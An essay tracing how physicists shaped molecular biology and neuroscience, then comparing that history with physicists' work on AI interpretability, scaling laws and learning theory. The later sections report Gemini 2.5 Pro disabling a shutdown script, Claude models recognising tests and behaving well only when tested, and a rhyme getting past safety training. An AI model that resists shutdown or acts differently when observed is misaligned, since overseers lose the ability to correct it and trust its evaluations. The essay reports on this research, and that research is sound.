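Genetics was the main obstacle. Nearly all *Phycomyces* spores contain several nuclei, so a normal gene in one nucleus can hide a mutation in another. Crosses are slow because the sexual spores lie dormant for at least two months, whereas an experimenter can cross phages and count the offspring by the next day. Delbrück's laboratory isolated its first mutants with abnormal behaviour in 1967, about 14 years after he took up the fungus. According to Hayes, a colleague thought the group should have developed the genetics and biochemistry sooner, instead of producing models with little evidence.

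Later researchers tried for more than 20 years to insert DNA permanently into the fungus, and failed. Biologists found the gene for the light receptor in 2006, helped by its resemblance to a known gene from the mould *Neurospora*, which is much easier to study. Mutants of *madC*, a gene needed for bending towards light, had existed since the 1960s, but the gene itself remained unknown until *A Ras GTPase associated protein is involved in the phototropic and circadian* (Polaino, Villalobos-Escobedo et al., 2017) identified it.

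Hayes points out in Delbrück's defense that nobody studying other organisms had explained the basic mechanism of the senses by then either. But biochemists soon worked out how light produces a signal in the animal eye, largely using cattle retinas, which they could get in bulk. Late in life, Delbrück said he expected to make no great discoveries himself with *Phycomyces* but hoped his groundwork would let his successors make some.

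### How bacteria adapt exactly

Delbrück's 1968 article also praised Julius Adler, a biochemist in Wisconsin who was using bacterial genetics to study how *E. coli* finds food. This proved a better way to study adaptation. The bacterium swims in a straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. When the concentration of an attractive substance rises, the bacterium tumbles less often. If the concentration then stays constant, tumbling returns to its old rate within minutes, however high the concentration is.

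In 1997 two physicists, Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler, asked how this return could be so exact when the amounts of the proteins involved vary from cell to cell. Active receptors on the cell make it tumble. The attractant makes receptors less active, and small chemical tags called methyl groups make them more active. One enzyme adds the tags and another removes them. Barkai and Leibler assumed that the first enzyme works at a constant rate, *r*, and that the second acts only on active receptors. In the simplest version, if *a* is the number of active receptors and *k* is a constant,

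rate of change in the number of tags = *r* − *ka*

The number of tags stops changing only when *a* = *r*/*k*, which does not depend on the amount of attractant. Adding attractant lowers *a*, so tags accumulate until *a* returns to exactly its old value. Engineers call this integral feedback and use it in cruise control to keep a car at the same speed on a hill.

Surprisingly, the model predicted that changing the amount of the first enzyme would alter how often the bacteria normally tumble and how long they take to adapt, but that adaptation would still be exact. In 1999 Uri Alon, with Michael Surette, Barkai and Leibler, confirmed this by varying the enzyme over a roughly hundredfold range. Adaptation is less precise for some attractants, such as the amino acid serine. Still, the result is close to what Delbrück had wanted from *Phycomyces*, a simple principle behind a sense that works in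 very different conditions.

### Network motifs

Alon, another physicist by training, then looked for patterns that recur in many biological networks. In 2002 his group compared the network of genes that control one another in *E. coli* with random networks in which each gene kept its number of links. One pattern, the feed-forward loop, occurred 40 times, compared with about seven expected by chance. In this loop, gene X switches on gene Y, and X and Y together switch on gene Z. If Z requires both, it switches on only after enough of Y's product has built up, so it responds only to a lasting signal to X. Alon's group then measured such a delay in the genes that let *E. coli* digest the sugar arabinose.

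Alon called such patterns network motifs and suggested that natural selection had favoured them for what they do. In 2004 Yael Artzy-Randrup and colleagues objected that whether a pattern is unusually common depends on the random network used for comparison. Nerve cells, for example, connect mostly to their neighbours, and a randomly wired network with the same tendency contains many of the same motifs without any selection. In 2006 Piers Ingram and colleagues showed that one motif can behave quite differently depending on the strengths of its links. Neither objection undermines the arabinose result, because Alon's group measured what the circuit did as well as counting how often its pattern occurred.

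### Rashevsky's spheres and Hopfield's memories

In the 1930s, Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist from Ukraine, had tried to found a mathematical biology at the University of Chicago with Rockefeller money. He treated the cell as a sphere and calculated how substances diffusing through it might cause it to divide. When he presented this work at Cold Spring Harbor in 1934, biologists objected that most cells are not spheres. He replied that mathematical science has to begin with simple cases.

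Delbrück would have agreed, but he looked for a simple case in nature and experimented on it. Rashevsky simplified the cell on paper, and his theories led to few measurements that biologists could make. He started a journal in 1939 and trained students, but most biologists ignored him. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the most influential paper in his journal in 1943. They treated a nerve cell as a switch that fires when its inputs reach a threshold.

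John Hopfield used such switches in 1982 to build a model of memory. He was a solid-state physicist who had already proposed how cells can copy molecules more accurately than simple chemical binding would allow. In his network, each neuron *i* has a state *x*ᵢ of +1 (firing) or −1 (silent), and every pair of neurons has a connection of strength *w*ᵢⱼ. To store a pattern, the network strengthens the connection between neurons that have the same state in it and weakens the connection between neurons that differ. Each neuron then repeatedly adds up its inputs, multiplied by their connections, and takes the sign of the total. This can never raise the quantity

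*E* = −½ Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ

which physicists recognised as the energy of a kind of magnet. The network therefore settles into a low point of *E*, and the stored patterns are low points.

Suppose four neurons store the pattern + + − −. The connections between the first two neurons and between the last two are then +1, and the other four are −1. If the network starts from the damaged pattern + − − −, the second neuron receives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and switches to +. This restores the stored pattern and lowers the energy from 0 to −6. *Genetic codes optimized as a traveling salesman problem* notes that a larger network can lose some neurons and still work.

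A network that stores too many patterns can no longer recall any of them properly. In a network of *N* neurons with *P* random patterns, the pattern being recalled pushes each neuron toward the correct sign with a strength of about *N*, while the other patterns add random interference of about √(*NP*). With 1,000 neurons and 100 patterns, the push is about 1,000 and the interference about 316, so fewer than one neuron in 1,000 gets the wrong sign at first. With 200 patterns, the interference rises to about 447 and about one neuron in 80 gets the wrong sign, and each error makes others more likely. In simulations, Hopfield found a limit of about 0.15*N* patterns, and physicists later calculated it as 0.138*N*.

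The model attracted many physicists to neuroscience and earned Hopfield a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* describes later uses of it in studies of how cells acquire their identities and how the brain represents places. The model is less secure as an account of real memory, because its energy argument needs connections that are equally strong in both directions. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* describes the brain's connections as mostly symmetric too, but this overstates their symmetry, since a typical synapse carries signals one way and there may be no synapse going back. It also notes that the original model left out the rhythms and random activity of the cortex.

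### Crick, Benzer and Brenner turn to the brain

Several founders of molecular biology also moved into neuroscience. Crick went to the Salk Institute in California in the 1970s and later worked on consciousness with Christof Koch, who had also trained in physics. In 1990 they proposed that we become aware of something when the neurons representing it fire in step, about 40 times a second. By 2003 they no longer thought synchronized firing was enough for awareness. In 1998 Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years, and he conceded in 2023.

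Crick did better when he asked what experimenters lacked. In 1979 he wrote that neuroscientists needed a way to switch off one type of neuron while leaving the rest alone. From 2005 a new tool transformed neuroscience by letting them control chosen neurons with light. It uses a protein from a single-celled alga that senses light and swims towards it.

Benzer began studying the behaviour of flies in the 1960s. He gave a group of flies repeated chances to move towards a lamp and sorted them by how many times they did, which let him pick out mutants by counting, much as he had with phage. In 1971 he and his student Ronald Konopka reported three mutants with abnormal daily rhythms, one with a 19-hour cycle, one with a 28-hour cycle and one with no rhythm. All three mutations lay in the same region, apparently in one gene. Mammals turned out to have related genes. Three other biologists won a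 Nobel Prize in 2017 for explaining how the fly's clock works.

Brenner chose a transparent worm about a millimetre long. Its hermaphrodite form has 302 neurons, and by 1986 his colleagues had mapped nearly all the connections between them. The map alone did not explain how the worm behaves. The worm was more immediately useful for studying development, and researchers used it to find genes for programmed cell death that humans share.

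### The radio and the microprocessor

Research on cell death grew until biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it. Yuri Lazebnik, who studied cell death at Cold Spring Harbor, felt that the more facts they collected, the less they understood. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he imagined biologists applying their usual methods to a broken transistor radio with about a hundred parts.

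Biologists trying to repair a broken radio would begin by buying many working ones and classifying the parts by shape and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time. A lucky researcher would find a wire whose loss stopped the music, and then the long metal antenna it led to. Another would find a second antenna, made of graphite, and the two researchers' camps would argue over which antenna mattered more until someone discovered the switch that selected between them. This work might help if one part had visibly burnt out, but not if several adjustable parts were set wrongly, because their appearance and connections would not show it.

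An engineer could repair the radio from a circuit diagram, which uses standard symbols and gives the value of each part. Lazebnik concluded that biology needed a similar formal and quantitative language. Bacterial adaptation supports this. Removing an enzyme shows that the cell needs it, but doesn't explain why adaptation stays exact when the amount of the enzyme changes a hundredfold. The genetic code is a good counterexample, because biologists solved it without such a language, largely by breaking genes and grinding up cells. Lazebnik's argument applies best where function depends on the combined settings of many parts.

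Jonas and Kording turned the joke into an experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They took the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers fully understand, and simulated all 3,510 of its transistors as it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then analysed the simulated chip as neuroscientists analyse a brain.

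Jonas and Kording first disabled each transistor in turn. In 1,565 cases nothing happened, and in 1,560 none of the games would start. Disabling any of the other 385 affected only some of the games. Each transistor is part of a simple operation, such as addition, that any program may use, but a naive observer might conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was specific to that game. Some transistors also switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, as neurons in the visual system respond to brightness. The five they examined had no direct part in setting that brightness.

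Other methods partly worked. One tested which regions of the chip influence which others. It correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which builds up results, but it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method, a statistical summary of all the activity, picked out the clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. None of these results explained how the chip computes.

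Jonas and Kording acknowledged that a brain is not a processor and that their test was narrow. They only observed the chip while games started, and never made it repeat a single operation such as addition. A good experimenter would try to do that, as Benzer did when he chose bacteria in which only phages with a working gene could grow. Jonas and Kording's result therefore counts more against collecting data without a hypothesis than against neuroscience as a whole. It is still a serious warning, because the methods produced plausible findings that only someone who already understood the chip could tell were wrong.

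### What separated the cases

The physicists who moved into biology more successfully usually worked on problems with an outcome they could count or measure quickly, a prediction that could fail, and a mechanism that other organisms shared.

| Case | What researchers measured | Prediction at risk | Shared by other organisms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heredity in phage | Plaques, by the million | How resistant bacteria vary between cultures | Yes, the genetic material and code |
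| Light responses of *Phycomyces* | Growth and bending of single stalks | The 1956 model, which held only in part | The receptor in other fungi, but not in animal eyes |
| Bacterial adaptation | Rate of tumbling | Exact adaptation with altered enzyme levels | The feedback principle, in some other cells |
| Rhythms in flies | Length of the daily cycle | That single genes set the rhythm | Yes, related genes in mammals |
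| Rashevsky's cells | Very little | Few that biologists tested | Assumed |
| Hopfield's memory | Errors in simulated recall | A storage limit, hard to test in a brain | Uncertain |
| Crick and Koch's consciousness | Neural rhythms | That firing in step is enough | Unknown |

*Phycomyces* is the awkward case, because Delbrück could measure its responses precisely and his model was testable. However, he could not cross it as quickly as phage.

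When Delbrück chose the fungus, he could have known that its crosses were slow, but not that its light receptor would differ from the eye's. He had taken the same risk with phage in the 1930s, when nobody knew whether the genes of viruses and humans were made of the same material.

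## The comparison with physicists entering AI interpretability and alignment

Hopfield's network also helped bring physicists into artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known AI systems today are language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Each is a neural network, a web of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Training starts from random weights, and a procedure called gradient descent then changes billions of them a little at a time to reduce the model's errors. Engineers design this procedure, but they do not design the finished model and cannot tell from its weights how it works.

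Interpretability researchers try to find out how AI models work, and alignment researchers try to make those models reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Both fields are young and attract people from other disciplines, so the founding of molecular biology looks like an encouraging precedent.

### The newcomers

Three of the seven founders of the AI company Anthropic trained as physicists. Jared Kaplan was a professor of theoretical physics at Johns Hopkins University, Sam McCandlish had a doctorate in the subject, and Dario Amodei wrote his physics thesis on recording from networks of neurons. A fourth founder, Chris Olah, has no university degree but did much to start mechanistic interpretability, the search for the parts of an artificial neural network that produce particular behaviour.

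Academic physicists have their own meeting places. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) mentions regular events at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics, Aspen and Les Houches, and a Simons collaboration on the physics of learning. Other programmes recruit more widely. The PIBBSS fellowship brings people from fields such as biology, physics and philosophy into AI safety, and the Anthropic Fellows Program supports outsiders who do research with Anthropic's staff.

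In the introduction to an interview with the researcher Neel Nanda, Wiblin wrote that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. The phage group took about a decade to reach about 100. Wiblin's figure includes researchers from all backgrounds. Physicists are only one kind of outsider in the field, as they were in molecular biology.

### What physicists have brought

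The most influential result came from measurement. In 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and recorded the loss of each, a number that rises as predictions get worse. When text and computation were plentiful, they found

loss ∝ *N*⁻⁰·⁰⁷⁶

where *N* is the number of weights. Doubling the size of a model therefore cuts its loss by about 5 per cent. Similar power laws held for the amount of text and the amount of computation. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, credits physical thinking with guiding this discovery, and says that such laws motivated large investments in energy, computing and data.

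Some of the advice that engineers took from the 2020 paper was wrong. It implied that with 100 times as much computation, they should make a model about 29 times as large and train it on only about 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about tenfold. They trained a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion word fragments, and it outperformed a model with 280 billion weights that had been trained with about the same computation but far less text. Reanalyses in 2024 traced much of the disagreement to the way Kaplan's group had counted weights and computation, which distorted the results most for small models. Another reanalysis found a faulty fit in Hoffmann's paper too, but correcting it didn't change the main advice. Target theory had a similar problem, because the proportionality it relied on was real but its estimate of the gene's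 size was poor.

Researchers are still working out why the loss follows a power law. Ganguli reports a recent explanation of how the loss depends on the amount of text, but Simon and colleagues say nobody can yet reliably predict the exponents for realistic models. They compare scaling laws to Boyle's law, which Delbrück cited in 1949 as a regularity that led physicists to a theory of gases.

Physicists also helped to explain why training works. The loss is like the height of a landscape that has one horizontal direction for each weight. Gradient descent goes downhill, so it could get stuck in a high hollow, where the ground curves upwards in every direction. If each direction at a level spot were independently equally likely to curve up or down, the chance that all *n* curved up would be 1/2ⁿ, which is one in 1,024 for ten directions and about one in 10³⁰ for a hundred. Ganguli explains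 that in a landscape with billions of directions, almost every level spot high up has some way down.

However, the directions in a real network are not chosen independently at random. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, warn that the early results rest on an analogy with disordered magnets, and that nobody has verified the analogy's assumptions for practical networks.

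Diffusion models, which generate many AI images, also came from physics. Engineers add random noise to pictures until they are unrecognisable, and train a network to reverse the process.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and 13 colleagues argued in April 2026 that such results are the beginnings of a theory they call learning mechanics. It would describe the course of training mainly through averages over many weights, much as a physicist describes a gas by its pressure without following each molecule, and would make numerical predictions that experiments could refute. In their view, mechanistic interpretability aims to be the biology of neural networks, and learning mechanics should be the physics.

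Part of their evidence comes from networks simple enough to solve exactly, such as deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that these networks learn the parts of a task one after another. The smallest example has two layers with one weight each, *a* and *b*, so the network multiplies its input by *u* = *ab*. If the correct multiplier is *s*, the loss is ½(*s* − *u*)².

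With very small steps, gradient descent changes *a* at the rate *b*(*s* − *u*) and *b* at the rate *a*(*s* − *u*). If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and

d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

At first *u* hardly changes, because neither weight has much effect while the other is small. Then *u* rises quickly and slows as it approaches *s*.

A larger network may have many such components to learn. With suitable data and starting weights, each component follows its own copy of this equation. Suppose a strong component has *s* = 4, a weak one *s* = 1, and both start at *u* = 0.001. In a one-layer network, the equation would be d*u*/d*t* = *s* − *u*. The table gives the percentage of each component that each network has learned.

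| Time | Two layers, strong component | Two layers, weak component | One layer, either component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 1 | 63 |
| 2 | 100 | 5 | 86 |
| 3 | 100 | 29 | 95 |
| 4 | 100 | 75 | 98 |
| 5 | 100 | 96 | 99 |

The one-layer network learns both components at the same pace, whereas the two-layer network has learned nearly all of the strong component when it has learned only a twentieth of the weak one. Simon and colleagues report that realistic networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. The example matters to interpretability researchers because an ability that seems to appear suddenly during training may have been growing smoothly from a very low level.

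But a linear network can only compute what a single layer could, however many layers it has. Researchers have solved some special cases of more realistic networks, but they have no general method.

### Small models in place of phage

Four conditions helped the phage group succeed. Phages were simple but shared the essentials of heredity with other organisms, researchers in different laboratories used the same strains, a numerical test could distinguish between two explanations, and there was a common mechanism to find. Anyone who expects AI research to repeat the group's success has to assume that similar conditions hold for models.

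Small models can stand in for large ones for some purposes. Before training a model, engineers must choose its learning rate, the size of the steps in gradient descent. Normally the best rate falls as a network gets wider, so a rate that suits a small model is wrong for a large one. Theorists studying infinitely wide networks worked out how to rescale the settings so that the best rate stays nearly the same as width increases. Engineers can now find the rate on a small model, which costs less to train, and use it on a large one.

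Small models are a less reliable guide to what large ones have learned. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small are very different from the leading systems, so researchers who study them may be investigating quirks that do not generalise. Nanda's group still sees room for such projects, but wants a better justification for them.

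The phage group's experience supports this warning. The seven phages it agreed to study all killed their hosts, so none could have revealed lysogeny. Similarly, studying a model too weak to distinguish a test from ordinary use cannot show how a stronger model behaves when it can tell the difference. Small models are therefore better suited to questions about training than about deception.

### Shared models and shared tests

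Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so researchers can all work on the same one, as the phage group worked on the same strains under the Phage Treaty. The model is a better standard in one respect, because a copied file of weights is identical to the original, whereas stocks of phage T4 slowly accumulate mutations.

Researchers share tools as well. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe a network's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. They released their code and trained autoencoders for popular open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved another method of identifying which concepts a model is representing, incorporating an earlier refinement called the R-lens. They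 released their version with a demonstration on an open model.

The field has been less successful at agreeing on how to judge results. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the field's standards as still evolving and propose a common framework for evaluating claims on five dimensions.

A shared measure can also be the wrong one, as Nanda's group found with sparse autoencoders. These tools break a network's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers compared versions by how accurately they could rebuild the original activity from a few components. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much an improvement mattered. The group had also predicted that classifiers built from these components would do better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody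 had thought to look for, but the group concluded that they did not justify how much the field was investing in them. A phage researcher's count of plaques had a clearer meaning, because Ellis and Delbrück had shown at the start that a single phage could make a plaque.

### Deciding between hypotheses

Luria and Delbrück learned how resistance arises by comparing many separate cultures in the fluctuation test. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, similarly compares many separate training runs. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she explains that models trained the same way from different random weights can end up with different internal structures and behaviour. If a structure and a behaviour vary together across many runs, they are probably connected. This evidence is weaker than that from the fluctuation test, where the two explanations of resistance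 predicted different distributions. But it is stronger than any evidence a researcher could get from one finished model.

Saphra thinks researchers should study training as biologists study evolution, and adapts Dobzhansky's remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. For instance, some image-recognition networks have neurons that respond strongly only to one kind of object, such as cats. When researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, performance improved, even though it had seemed obvious that the networks needed them. The neurons may be vestigial, left over from an early stage of training.

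Many interpretability researchers test a neuron by altering it in the finished model and seeing what goes wrong. Saphra objects that the neuron may interact with much of the network, so the damage may not reveal its function. The microprocessor study had found the same problem with transistors. Watching a model train can provide better evidence. In one type of language model, for example, an internal structure formed just before the model began to improve rapidly at difficult grammar.

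Learning mechanics makes more exact predictions, though so far mostly about training. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss landscape, the slope at a distance *x* from the lowest point is *cx*, where *c* is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate *η* changes *x* to

(1 − *ηc*)*x*

With *η* = 0.1 and *c* = 15, each step multiplies *x* by −0.5, so the network overshoots but settles. With *c* = 25, each step multiplies it by −1.5, and the swings grow. The boundary is at *c* = 2/*η*, here 20. In experiments that used all the training data at every step, the largest curvature rose to about 2/*η* and stayed there. In real valleys, which are not perfect parabolas, the growing swings push the network towards flatter ground. Theorists can explain why the curvature stops at this value, but not fully why it rises.

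Researchers can sometimes find a good test of why a model behaves as it does without looking inside it. Nanda's group investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. This could have been a sign of dangerous goals, but the model's written reasoning suggested that two incompatible instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

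### Is there a common mechanism?

Bacteria, phages and people use nearly the same genetic code, most likely because they inherited it from common ancestors. Neural networks do not have common ancestors in this sense, but engineers train them by similar methods on similar data. Simon and colleagues compare the resulting similarities to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at similar solutions.

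There is some evidence that different models converge. Diffusion models with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of models trained on images. But this apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity, and they do not know how widely it occurs.

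Even real convergence might be too loose to help as much as the genetic code did. A squid's eye and a human eye both focus light with a lens, but the layers of their retinas are in opposite orders, so someone who worked out the wiring of one could not assume the other was the same. Biochemists, by contrast, could work out a triplet's meaning in bacteria and then apply it to almost any organism.

Interpretability researchers also do not agree on what they are looking for. They often describe a network in terms of features, patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, but Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of a feature as an open problem. Geneticists made useful maps of chromosomes before they agreed on whether genes were real, so a missing definition need not stop progress. But genes turned out to be stretches of a molecule that chemists could isolate, and features may not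 have such clear boundaries.

### Averages and narrow failures

In 2025 researchers debated whether physics or biology was the better guide to interpretability. Those who favoured physics complained that breaking models into features only adds to the complexity, because it produces millions of features that can combine in an astronomical number of ways. They hoped for a few general principles, like those that describe a gas by its temperature and pressure.

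Critics replied that such principles could miss the failures that matter most. A short rhyme may be enough to bypass a model's safety training. A model that gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million behaves, on average, almost the same as one that never does. The critics also argued that a quantity is useful for safety only if engineers can control it predictably and with few resources.

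This is a strong objection to relying on averages, but physicists have other methods. Luria and Delbrück drew their evidence from the spread of the counts, not the mean. Benzer isolated extremely rare phages by using bacteria in which only they would grow. Safety researchers need a comparable way to make rare failures stand out. A general law of learning is unlikely to provide one, and Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning.

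### Two laboratories change course

Nanda's group announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now chooses problems relevant to safety, measures progress on a specific task, and tries simple methods first. The group aims to find out within two weeks whether a new approach shows promise.

The group cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of what partial understanding can achieve. The company's existing alignment tests had found no misaligned behaviour in the model, but it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team identified a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. The correction was partial, so the true rate may differ, but the original result of zero was clearly misleading.

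One critic of the new approach argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Nanda's group agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought the field already had too much curiosity-driven work because researchers enjoy it.

A strict two-week limit would have stopped Perutz's work on haemoglobin long before he succeeded, though an earlier test of his first method might have saved him years. The two-week check used by Nanda's group would not necessarily have ended his research, because the group allows people to continue with a hard problem if they deliberately choose to.

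Anthropic made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to explain networks fully, but now gave more attention to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text were already useful for monitoring, though not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The need had also become more urgent. Developers often check a model by reading its written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing its reasoning down. Misbehaviour by AI systems on real computer networks had created a demand for investigations into its causes.

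Neither team has shown that a complete explanation is impossible, and Nanda's group says it might still come with more time and investment. Molecular biologists took 18 years to get from the 1935 paper on the gene as a molecule to the double helix, and biochemists took another 13 to complete the table of the genetic code.

### Easier experiments, harder conditions

AI researchers can observe and manipulate what they study far more easily than the phage group could. Delbrück complained in 1946 that he could not even count the phages inside a living cell. A researcher with a model's weights can record everything that happens inside the model, change a single connection and run it again from exactly the same state. Simon and colleagues therefore say that the obstacle is complexity rather than lack of access.

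Researchers outside the companies often have much less access. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that they can seldom examine the insides of commercial models. Companies that do allow it rarely provide copies saved during training, and outsiders even more rarely see more than one training run of a large model. Her method depends on comparing many runs. Phage researchers could repeat an experiment with cheap broth and a few dishes, but repeating the training of a leading model would cost many millions of dollars.

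Companies also replace their models every few months, so a method that works on one may fail on its successor. For example, written reasoning has become less useful for monitoring models. Researchers can keep using an old open model as a standard, but it may lack the abilities that make the newest models worrying.

Unlike a phage, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente's group found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes represented a situation as a test without saying so, and confirmed this with independent methods. Researchers can read a model's internal activity without disturbing it, so they avoid the difficulty Bohr raised for biology, that observing an organism closely might destroy what the biologist wanted to study. Their problem is closer to one that psychologists have with human subjects, who may act differently if they guess what an experiment is for.

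AI might also solve the problem before human scientists do. Simon and colleagues think it unlikely that AI working alone will suddenly produce a theory of learning. They also argue that people overseeing AI systems will need a theory they can understand. The second argument is stronger because it does not depend on how quickly AI improves.

Alignment also differs from molecular biology because its aim depends on what people want, while the fact that genes are made of DNA does not. When Gemini received conflicting instructions about finishing its work and shutting down, researchers could discover which instruction it would follow, but people still had to decide which one it should follow.
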